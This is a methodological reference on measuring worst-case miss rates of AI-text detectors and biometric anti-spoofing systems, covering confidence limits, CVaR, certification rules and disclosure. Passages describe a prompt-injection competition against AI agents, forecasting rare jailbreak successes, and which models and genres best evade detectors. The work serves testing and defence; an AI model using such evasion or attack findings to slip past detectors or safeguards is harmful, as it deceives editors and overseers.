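Both detectors judged the same 33 passages, so the overlap between the last two intervals doesn't determine which detector is worse. A better comparison counts only the passages on which they disagree. The evidence against Pangram is strongest if it missed all 12 passages that GPTZero missed and four more. Even then, when two equally good detectors disagree on four passages, the same one will miss all four one time in eight.

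### The highest of several noisy rates

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 10% in all nine cells of 33 passages. Some cells will look worse than others by chance, and the highest observed rate will average about 18%. The exaggeration grows if the tester divides the same passages more finely:

| 297 passages, true miss rate 10% everywhere | Average of the highest observed rate |
|---|---|
| 3 cells of 99 | 13% |
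| 9 cells of 33 | 18% |
| 27 cells of 11 | 31% |

A detector can therefore look worse than its rival just because its tester used a finer grid.

Researchers who study whether models work equally well for different groups of people have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups. They tried six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst. All six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups.

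Bootstrapping, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data, can overstate how much performance varies between groups. In 1,000 simulations where all groups had the same true performance, the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value, zero. Lum and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the variance due to sampling and resampling. Their method shows whether a detector's miss rates really vary, but it doesn't estimate the highest one.

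The highest measured rate overstates the true rate more when the worst cell barely stands out from the others. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the highest of several estimates and putting an ordinary 90% interval around it. The interval contained the true value in under 1% of simulations when there was no real difference, in 78% when the difference was moderate and in 89% when it was large.

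Pangram's worst cell stands out, with 16 misses against five in the next worst. If Pangram's true miss rate were 10% in every cell, the chance of 16 or more misses in any of the nine cells would be below one in a million. Originality.ai's worst cells had 13, 11 and nine misses, so its highest miss rate, 39%, is more likely than Pangram's to be an overestimate.

This can also mislead developers. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that the option that looks best in one experiment often does worse in later ones. Similarly, the cell that looks worst in a detector's first test will tend to look better in a second. In the example with a true rate of 10% everywhere, a developer who retrained the detector between the two tests would see that cell improve from about 18% to about 10%, even if the retraining had no effect.

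### Cells without a single miss

A small cell can also make a detector look too good. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* attacks is (1 − *m*)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out the miss rates for which this chance is below *a* = 5%. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − *m*)<sup>n</sup> = *a*, so

upper limit = 1 − *a*<sup>1/n</sup>

Pangram missed none of GPT-5.5's 33 blog imitations. With no misses in 33 passages, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/33</sup> = 8.7%, so Pangram's true miss rate on these imitations could still be nearly as high as its average miss rate.

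Any of the nine cells' limits could be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the cells, so that *a* = 0.05/9. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%. The upper limit for a cell of 33 passages without a miss then rises to 14.6%.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of attacks a detector has to catch without a miss:

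| To show a miss rate below | One cell | Each of nine cells, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 50 |
| 5% | 59 | 102 |
| 1% | 299 | 517 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,191 |

A tester who wants only an upper limit on the worst cell's miss rate does not need the correction. They can calculate an ordinary 95% upper limit for each cell and report the highest. This figure is too low only if the limit for the truly worst cell is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. So if the tester runs 299 attacks in each cell and the detector misses none, they can claim with 95% confidence that the worst miss rate is below 1%.

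The tester needs the correction to set a separate limit for every cell, say 10% for fiction and 60% for science, with 95% confidence that none of them is too low. The tester also needs it to show that a detector has a weak cell, because they searched nine cells to find one. The corrected interval for Pangram's worst cell runs from 27% to 70%, so the weakness is still clear.

Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary when cells overlap, as "all scientific text" and "all text by Gemini" do. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead uses the bootstrap to find limits that hold for all groups at once, and proves that they reach the stated confidence as the sample grows. But the bootstrap is little help for a cell without misses, because if the detector caught all 33 passages, every resample also has a miss rate of zero.

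Requiring zero misses would also fail many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 attacks in a single cell, and one with a true miss rate of 0.1% has only about a 1% chance of catching all 517 in each of nine cells. A tester can allow for an occasional miss by using a larger sample. For example, one miss in 473 attacks is still enough to show that the miss rate is below 1%.

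### Testing the weak cell again

The simplest way to correct an exaggerated maximum is to pick the weakest-looking cell with one half of the data and measure its miss rate with the other. Because the second half wasn't used to pick the cell, it gives an unbiased estimate of that cell's miss rate, and an ordinary confidence interval is valid. A tester who can produce new attacks can use the whole second half on the few cells that looked weakest.

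Neufeld and colleagues explain why such a method can be preferable to Bonferroni. They simulated a set of candidates with one true highest. Bonferroni intervals meant to have 90% coverage contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a different candidate ranked highest by chance. A user of these intervals would therefore be overconfident when the choice was wrong. Sample splitting keeps its coverage guarantee whichever candidate is selected.

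However, a fresh sample only measures the miss rate of the cell the tester chose, which may not be the worst one. Suppose eight cells have a true miss rate of 10% and the ninth has 20%, with 33 passages in each. The highest observed rate averages 22%, slightly above the true 20%. But the tester picks the worst cell only 59% of the time, so the miss rate in the fresh sample averages 0.59 × 20% + 0.41 × 10%, or about 16%. Retesting the three weakest cells instead of one makes the tester less likely to leave out the worst.

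The method also assumes that the two halves are independent and that the detector is the same in both. Makers of AI-text detectors can update them without notice, so the tester should record the version and finish both rounds on that version.

### Repeated attempts and related texts

In all these formulas, the sample size is the number of independent attacks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that counting repetitions as new tasks makes the standard error too small. In its example, an AI agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48% of attempts. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3, because the test covers only 20 tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would shrink the first figure towards zero, but not the second.

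A tester who runs 20 AI-written essays through a paraphrasing tool 20 times each would make the same mistake by claiming a sample of 400.

False-positive rates have this problem too. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, which came from 99 authors with five passages each. If the passages were independent, its false-positive rate would be below 0.6% with 95% confidence. If a detector always treats one author's passages alike, there are only 99 independent observations, and the limit rises to 3.0%. The correct limit is probably somewhere in between.

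### Borrowing strength from other cells

Statisticians who estimate, say, poverty rates in small districts improve a noisy estimate by using data from other districts. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply this idea to tests of AI systems. One of the models they build on, the Fay–Herriot model, combines a cell's observed rate *z*<sub>c</sub> with the rate *r*<sub>c</sub> that a regression predicts from the cell's characteristics:

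estimate = *γ*<sub>c</sub> *z*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *γ*<sub>c</sub>) *r*<sub>c</sub>, where *γ*<sub>c</sub> = σ² / (σ² + *d*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *d*<sub>c</sub> is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and σ² is the variance of the true rates around the predictions. The adjustment hardly changes the observed rate for a large cell, but it moves the rate for a small cell most of the way to the prediction if σ² is small.

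Kawano and colleagues tested their methods on a benchmark and on real conversations with AI systems. They knew every outcome in both, so they could compare estimates from a sample with the true values. Smoothing gave more accurate estimates than using each category's data alone, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

Smoothing can hide the weakness that a worst-case test is meant to find. If the prediction for each of Pangram's nine cells is their average, 10%, a rough calculation gives σ² ≈ 0.022 and, for Gemini's scientific text, *d* ≈ 0.0076. The weight *γ* is then 0.74, and the estimate for this cell falls from 48% to 39%. The model treats part of the high rate as chance because the other eight cells are all at 15% or below. If Pangram really misses half of these passages, the model has removed a quarter of the real gap between this cell and the average.

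The model's two most important assumptions for small cells are that the error in each observed rate is normally distributed with a known variance and that the regression describes how cells differ. A cell with no misses has an estimated sampling variance of zero, so someone who used that estimate in the formula would wrongly treat the cell's miss rate as known exactly.

A tester should also not report the highest smoothed estimate as the worst miss rate. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) presents the Ghosh–Louis theorem, under which the estimates from such a model are less spread out than the true values. The highest estimate therefore tends to be too low. A tester can instead draw many complete sets of plausible miss rates from the fitted model and take the highest rate from each set. If the model is right, these maxima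 provide an estimate of the worst rate and its uncertainty.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, choose how much to smooth their estimates by checking predictions against held-out data. Their regression includes a separate term for every group, so with no smoothing it returns the ordinary estimates. They sampled 5,000 records of diabetes patients and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and sex, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. The regression gave much more accurate estimates for small groups than the ordinary method, and intervals up to 20% narrower.

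A competing method from *Model-based metrics* (2021) also uses the whole sample to estimate each group's performance. In Herlihy and colleagues' comparison, its intervals were even narrower, but they contained the true value less often than claimed. A narrow interval from a smoothing model can therefore be a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong.

Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in miss rates between their groups. They attribute this to the small samples and warn against reading it as proof that the model works equally well for everyone. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) also reports imprecise estimates for small groups of patients. A detector's developer who finds "no significant difference" between cells of 33 passages has not ruled out a weak cell either.

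### The mean of the worst few cells

A tester can get a steadier figure by averaging the worst few cells. This is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes. With nine cells of equal size, α = 1/3 means the average of the worst three:

| Miss rate on imitations | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
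| Worst cell | 48% | 36% | 39% |
| Worst two cells | 32% | 29% | 36% |
| Worst three cells | 25% | 24% | 33% |
| All nine cells | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The 12-point gap between Pangram and GPTZero in the worst cell shrinks to one point when the worst three are averaged. Averaging also reduces, but doesn't remove, the exaggeration that comes from picking the cells with the highest measured rates. In the example where every cell has a true miss rate of 10%, the worst three average about 15%, compared with 18% for the worst one.

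*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows that CVaR is the worst average performance over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. For a detector, CVaR is the highest miss rate attackers can achieve by raising each cell's share of attacks to at most 1/α times its share in the test. With α = 1/3, they could send at most a third of their attacks through any one of the nine cells. CVaR therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can send every attack through the worst cell.

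Li and colleagues suggest choosing α based on the application, for example by setting it to the size of the smallest group that the model must serve well. The tester can instead set the highest acceptable miss rate and find the smallest α that meets it. For a limit of 20%, that α is about 48% for Pangram, 46% for GPTZero and 89% for Originality.ai, ignoring sampling error. A lower α is better because the detector stays within the limit even for smaller parts of the data.

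Their method also works without predefined cells. It uses one part of the data to predict the expected error from characteristics such as length and topic. It then uses the other part to average the worst predictions, and corrects for errors in the first step.

CVaR needs less data when there are many cells because it allows for a few bad ones. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that reliably testing whether any group's performance is far from the average requires a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups. With CVaR, the required sample grows at most with the square root of that number. If the groups are 1,296 cells, the first sample size is a multiple of 1,296 and the second is at most a multiple of 36.

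### Cells and attacks outside the sample

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error within the conditions tested. It doesn't account for a chatbot the tester left out or a disguise someone invents after the test.

A regression can predict the miss rate in an untested cell only if that cell follows the same pattern as the others. Suppose Epoch AI had left out Gemini's scientific text. Adding the effects of genre and model in the other eight cells would have predicted a miss rate of 19% for Pangram and 17% for GPTZero. The observed rates were 48% and 36%, and nothing in the other eight cells could have shown that this combination would be so much worse.

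How a tester collects attacks within a cell also matters. Kawano and colleagues assume a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection. To show why, they sampled from a collection of rated chatbot answers, making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as the rest. When they analysed these samples as if they were random, the estimates were biased. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so the intervals contained the true value far less often than the stated 95%. Attacks that customers happen to report or contestants choose to submit aren't random samples either.

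### From hundreds of attempts to tens of thousands

Even if future attacks resemble the tested ones, attackers may make far more attempts than the test did. If an attack method succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of recording no successes, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such rare successes before they occur. They tested whether language models would reveal how to make dangerous chemicals or biological substances. A model's answers vary, so a request that it usually refuses may still succeed occasionally. The method uses these small probabilities:

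1. Estimate each test request's probability *p* of producing the harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the rarer, more dangerous requests expected in a larger sample.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of success that only one request in *n* reaches, the line implies

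−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*<sup>−k</sup>

where the ten highest scores determine *C* and *k*. For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of success and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The formula then predicts about 5% for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some forecasts were much further off, which raised the average error on a logarithmic scale to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones.

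In a smaller test, any answer containing a key piece of the instructions counted as a success. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts. This makes the method useful for warning that a larger deployment may be unsafe, but too imprecise to certify a very low risk.

To apply the method to a detector without randomness, a tester would need a different source of small probabilities. The tester could, for example, paraphrase each AI-written essay many times at random and record the share of versions that the detector misses, then forecast the highest share to expect among 10,000 essays.

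The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They did not study attackers who adapt. An attacker who revises each request after seeing the last answer is no longer drawing from the tested distribution, and may reach in a few dozen attempts a result that the fitted line predicts for only one request in a million. Searching directly for successful attacks avoids extrapolation, but a search can find inputs too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss a weakness among inputs it doesn't cover.

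## Reporting worst-case results

A tester can find a detector's weakest condition and still hide it in the published summary. Biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, has the most developed rules against this. These rules cover presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool the sensor with a mask, a photograph or a false fingerprint.

### One miss rate for each type of attack

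The international standard for testing defences against such attacks is ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually cited by its number, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It sorts attacks into species. A species is a set of fakes made by one method from different people's features, such as gelatine copies of twenty people's fingertips. For each species the tester calculates an attack presentation classification error rate:

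APCER = attacks of that species accepted as genuine / all attacks of that species

This is the miss rate of a single cell. The false-positive rate has its own name, BPCER, for bona fide presentation classification error rate.

The introduction to the standard uses an example to explain why pooled figures mislead. One system catches every attack of nine species and none of the tenth, while another catches 85% of the attacks of each species. The first system has the higher average, 90%, but ISO/IEC calls it worse for security because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time. The first system is better if the operator can keep attackers from using that species.

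Researchers often summarise the results by taking the highest rate. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) defines the overall APCER as the maximum over species, and *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) describes it the same way. The 2023 standard is less strict than these papers suggest:

| Result for a presentation attack detector | Status in the 2023 text |
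|---|---|
| APCER for each species | Mandatory |
| Numbers of attacks caught and missed, in total and by species | Mandatory |
| False-positive rate | Mandatory |
| Highest APCER among species up to a given attack potential | Recommended in the text, optional in its summary table |
| A single figure that combines APCER and the false-positive rate | Not allowed |

Attack potential measures what an attack requires, including time, expertise and equipment. A mask that takes a specialist a month to make therefore doesn't count against a system that only has to resist amateurs.

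ISO/IEC argues for reporting the maximum on the assumption that an attacker will use the most effective fake within their means. It concedes that attackers who pick a fake at random, or because it is easy to make, will succeed less often. It also warns that the results give no information about untested attacks.

The rules for complete systems, which also check whether a face or finger matches the enrolled person, are less consistent. The tester must add the share of attacks accepted to the share of legitimate users rejected and report the sum. In the standard's example, one setting accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of legitimate users, while another accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of legitimate users. The sums are 65% and 42%, so the second setting looks better even though it accepts far more attacks. A buyer concerned with security should read the two rates separately.

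### Papers that pool the types

Some papers use the standard's terms for a different calculation. *Cross-ethnicity Face Anti-spoofing Recognition Challenge* (2020) cites the ISO/IEC metrics, but its formula divides all missed attacks by all attacks, whatever their type. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) also pools the attack types in its formula, but notes that the standard treats each type separately.

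For the system that misses only the tenth species, the pooled APCER is 10% and the maximum is 100%. Readers therefore need to check how each paper calculates APCER before comparing the numbers.

Many papers average APCER and the false-positive rate into a single score, ACER. If the same system never flags a legitimate user, its ACER is 5% when calculated from the pooled APCER and 50% when calculated from the maximum. Even an ACER based on the maximum can hide a weakness, because a low false-positive rate offsets a high miss rate.

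### Ten recipes for a false finger

In *An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems*, Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues (2016) applied a draft of the standard to four fingerprint sensors. They made fake fingers with ten recipes, using materials such as gelatine, latex, white glue and Play-Doh. An attack succeeded if the sensor captured a usable image that matched the real finger.

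When the owners of the fingers cooperated in making the copies, 10% of attacks on the optical sensor succeeded. The results by material, with the number of successes worked out from the published percentages, were:

| Material | Successful attacks on the optical sensor |
|---|---|
| Silicone | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gelatine | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| Play-Doh | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Latex mixed with graphite | 1 of 6 (17%) |
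| Silicone mixed with graphite | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Latex, and two materials with graphite on the surface | 0 of 103 |

The maximum is 33%, but it comes from six attempts, and its 95% interval is 10% to 70%. The gelatine result is better supported, with an interval of 16% to 45%. Reporting only the maximum would omit the sample size and two other materials that work about as well.

How the attacker obtains the fingerprint matters as much as the material. Attacks on the thermal sensor succeeded 6% of the time with the owner's cooperation and 1% without it. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues reported the two rates separately, so readers can use the one that fits the attacker they expect.

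### Limits per type in certification

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes ways to log in without passwords, sets pass marks for each type of attack in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Accredited laboratories run its tests. Google sets its own limits for phones in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*. Both documents divide attacks into an easier Level A and a harder Level B.

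| Certification or class | Highest success rate for any one type | Highest success rate for all types pooled |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, login devices, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | No limit |
| FIDO, login devices, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | No limit |
| FIDO, remote face checks | 7% | Under 4% |
| Android Class 3 (strongest) | 40% | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Android Class 1 | 40% | 30% |

FIDO requires testing against six Level A and eight Level B attack types. A 2018 draft of its rules was more lenient, allowing one type at each level to succeed more than 20% of the time, provided it stayed below 50%.

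Remote face checks, in which people prove their identity with a selfie and a document, have to meet both an average limit and a worst-case limit across fourteen types of attack. The worst-case limit applies to each type separately and protects against an attacker who knows which type the system detects least well. The average limit prevents a system from coming close to the 7% worst-case limit on every type.

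Android's limits rely much more on averages. In Class 3, Level A attacks as a group may succeed up to 7% of the time, and Level B attacks up to 20%. Suppose a tester makes equally many attacks of six Level A types and eight Level B types, and a phone accepts 40% of one Level A type and nothing else. The success rate is 6.7% for Level A and 2.9% overall, so the phone meets the Class 3 limits for spoofing. It would fail at every FIDO level. Google strongly recommends a Class 3 limit of 7% for each attack type, but doesn't require it.

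The 7% limit is older than the current classes. Google (2018) introduced a spoof acceptance rate because the existing error rates ignored active attackers, and used the 7% limit to separate strong biometrics from weak ones.

Android is stricter about how the tester presents each fake. Before measuring, the tester bends printed photographs at the cheeks, varies the lighting, and moves the fake around the phone in steps of ten degrees. The tester then uses the position that unlocks the phone most reliably for the measurement. The rate for each type of fake therefore applies to an attacker who has already practised.

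These limits apply to a single attempt. FIDO's remote face checks may allow up to five attempts, and the laboratory switches this limit off during the test. If attempts are independent, an attack type that succeeds 7% of the time has a 30% chance of succeeding within five attempts. An Android phone with a Class 2 biometric can fall back to a PIN after three failures, but an attack type that succeeds 40% of the time has a 78% chance of succeeding within three attempts, also assuming independence.

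A system can pass FIDO certification without anyone measuring how often some attacks succeed. For example, an attacker can feed a fake video directly into the software of a remote face check instead of showing it to the camera. Developers have to document their protection against this attack, but the laboratory only checks the documents.

FIDO laboratories must record the success rate for each type of attack, but published results often contain a single figure. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports a success rate below 1% in 2,100 attempts on a fingerprint sensor, which means at most 20 successes. If the attempts were spread evenly over 14 types, each type would have 150, and up to ten successes in any one type would still meet the 7% limit. A buyer can't tell from the overall rate whether the most successful type works almost never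 or 6.7% of the time.

The FIDO Alliance's (2024) face verification certificate for iProov shows a 0.00% rate of successful attacks. Pooling the attack types can't have hidden a poor result for one of them, because no attack succeeded. But the certificate doesn't give the number of attempts. With 150 attempts per type, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate for a single type would be 2.0%.

### When one good fake is enough

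The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, are stricter. Evaluators first measure whether a biometric system detects a standard set of fakes often enough. If it does, they try to build a fake that gets past it. If one does so reliably, the system fails, however good its detection rates were. ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls such a fake a "golden fake".

Evaluators search for attacks only up to a chosen attack potential, so a system that passes may not resist stronger attackers. Within that limit, however, a good average score can't make up for one reliable attack.

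ISO/IEC 19989-3, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), adapts this procedure to presentation attacks. It covers minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for the measuring stage, and variations on known fakes for the attacking stage. It also gives example calculations of attack potential. The standard came up for periodic review in July 2025.

Error rates per type show how a detector performs against attackers who use known recipes, while the search for a golden fake comes closer to testing it against attackers who adapt. The developer of an AI-text detector could likewise publish both a grid of miss rates and the results of having experts attack the detector for a fixed number of hours.

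### Attempts and scenarios for AI agents

For an AI agent that reads web pages or emails, an attack type corresponds to a scenario, such as making the agent forward a password. Counting scenarios instead of attempts can greatly change the result. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

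Both figures are correct. The first describes a single attempt by a participant, and the second describes what a crowd achieved with about 12,000 attempts. The second is more relevant if attackers share their methods. A developer who publishes only one of them should at least state the number of attempts.

Evaluators also need to report results separately for each setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed about twice as often when it operated a computer through screenshots as it did overall, so a company that plans to use it that way needs the higher figure.

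A useful table for an agent would therefore have a row for each combination of setting and scenario, and columns for the attack success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. CAISI's test of repeated attempts showed that the rate after one attempt can't substitute for the others. The developer should also state whether attackers could revise their attacks after seeing the agent's response, and whether separate filters were on.

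### A one-page report

The form below is this reference's proposal and not part of any standard. Its entries describe Originality.ai's results in Epoch AI's test of style imitation, where it was the only one of the three detectors that wrongly flagged human writing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2, default setting, June 2026 |
| Attacker | Wants one AI-written passage of about 500 words to pass as human. Can choose among three models and show the model five samples of an author's writing. Doesn't edit the passage or test it first. The task fixes the genre. |
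| Average miss rate | Imitations: 53 of 297, or 18% (95% interval 14% to 23%). Basic prompts: 1 of 297, or 0.3%. |
| Worst cell | Scientific imitations by GPT-5.5: 13 of 33, or 39% (20% to 63%, corrected for the choice among nine cells) |
| Worst case for each genre | Fiction 9%, blogs 33%, science 39%, all with GPT-5.5 |
| False positives | Fiction: 16 of 165. Blogs: 2 of 165. Science: 1 of 165. Each group has 33 authors. |
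| Adaptive effort | None |
| Not tested | Paraphrasing tools, editing by hand, other lengths, other models, human writers who are not established authors |
| Irregularities | The testers cut overlong passages by GPT-5.5 and removed the last sentences of other passages to match. They rescored two passages by hand after the upload failed. |

The grid of counts belongs on the same page:

| Imitations missed, out of 33 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
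|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Blogs | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Science | 7 | 13 | 9 |

A seller could truthfully advertise that the detector caught 91% of the AI text in this test (540 of 594 passages). The form lets buyers find the figures that apply to them. A scientific journal editor has to expect an informed cheat to get about two in five passages through. A fiction magazine editor has to expect only 9% to get through, but the detector also flags one in ten human passages as AI.

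The form gives the number of authors because the 16 false alarms in fiction could come from as few as four writers. A university would also want results for groups that this test lacks, such as students who write in a second language. FIDO has an optional test of this kind for biometric systems, which must reject fewer than 6% of legitimate users in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups.

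"None" under adaptive effort means the test included no adaptive attackers, so a writer who checks drafts privately could do better than 39%. If the test had included them, the entry would give the hours they spent, the number of submissions they made and their best result.

The date and version help readers judge whether a result is still current. A buyer who reads the form a year later should ask for a new test.

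### Who draws the cells

A seller can make a weak cell disappear by merging it with stronger ones. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. The same 16 misses can appear in any of these figures:

| Cell reported | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific imitations by Gemini | 16 of 33 | 48% |
| All scientific imitations | 25 of 99 | 25% |
| All imitations by Gemini | 20 of 99 | 20% |
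| All imitations | 30 of 297 | 10% |
| All AI passages | 30 of 594 | 5% |

A competitor can do the opposite. If it divided Gemini's 33 scientific passages at random into eleven groups of three, on average Pangram would have missed every passage in about one group. The competitor could give that group a plausible label, such as "papers on fluid dynamics", and announce a miss rate of 100%.

Even honest testers have to decide which attacks count as one type. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues treated fresh Play-Doh and Play-Doh that had dried for 30 minutes as separate types. On the thermal sensor, about 4 of 126 attacks with fresh Play-Doh succeeded (3%), and 3 of 27 with the dried kind (11%). Merging the two gives a rate of 5%. Under a limit of 7% per type, the sensor would pass if the two were merged but fail if they were kept separate.

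The number of possible types does not help settle this. ISO/IEC notes that varying the age, moisture, temperature and mixture of materials makes it easy to define tens of thousands of species of false fingerprint.

The best protection is to define the cells before anyone sees the results. The plan should list the conditions, the number of attacks in each cell and the reasons for leaving any out. A good boundary between cells follows a choice that an attacker can make. Writers can choose between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so these belong in separate cells. A random group of three shouldn't be its own cell, because a writer can't choose to be in it.

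Sellers shouldn't draw up the plan alone, because they could merge the cells they know are weak. FIDO sets the number of types, and its laboratories need approval for the types they use on any biometric feature the requirements don't cover. A buyer without such a scheme can ask an independent tester to choose.

If testers discover a weakness their plan didn't cover, they can still report it separately as an unplanned finding and confirm it with fresh attacks. If they also publish the counts for every planned cell, readers can merge cells themselves and see how much the result changes.

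### Publishing a weakness

A full report shows both buyers and attackers where a detector fails. For public summaries, ISO/IEC therefore lets testers blur or remove sensitive details, such as instructions for making fakes and the vulnerabilities of particular systems.

The harm from publishing a worst-case result depends on what attackers already know and what defenders do with the information. Consider again the detector that misses 1% of attacks in one condition and 60% in another. Ordinary attackers use the weak condition 10% of the time. Suppose 10% of attacks come from people who know about the weakness and always use it, and publication would raise this share to 50%. The overall miss rate would rise from 12% to 33%.

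Now suppose that buyers who read the report add a second check for the weak condition and bring its miss rate down to *w*. The overall miss rate becomes

0.5 × (0.9 × 1% + 0.1*w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.45% + 0.55*w*

This is below the original 12% if *w* is less than about 21%. So in this example, publication helps if buyers can remove roughly two thirds of the weakness, and hurts if they can do little about it.

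Secrecy protects least where attackers can test the detector themselves, as anyone can with a commercial AI-text detector.

Buyers also rarely need everything an attacker would want. A journal has to know that its detector misses about half of some scientific imitations, so that it can add another check. It doesn't need the prompt that produced them. A tester can use this difference to release the results in stages:

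1. The developer receives everything, including examples, and a deadline of perhaps 90 days to fix the weakness.
2. Existing customers learn which condition is weak and how weak it is, and agree to keep this confidential while they add other checks.
3. The public sees the average and the worst-cell miss rate from the start, with a general description such as "one type of scientific text".
4. When the developer has fixed the weakness or the deadline has passed, the tester publishes the full grid. The tester can still hold back a recipe if it would enable serious harm and no fix exists.

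The third step keeps a developer from using secrecy to sell a weak product during the first two. It works only if someone outside the company can check the published maximum, because a developer who withholds the full grid of results could also have merged its cells. An independent laboratory can hold the full grid and confirm that the maximum is correct.

The deadline should be shorter when criminals are already using the weakness, since silence then mainly keeps victims uninformed. It can be longer for a detector built into hardware, which owners may need months to replace.
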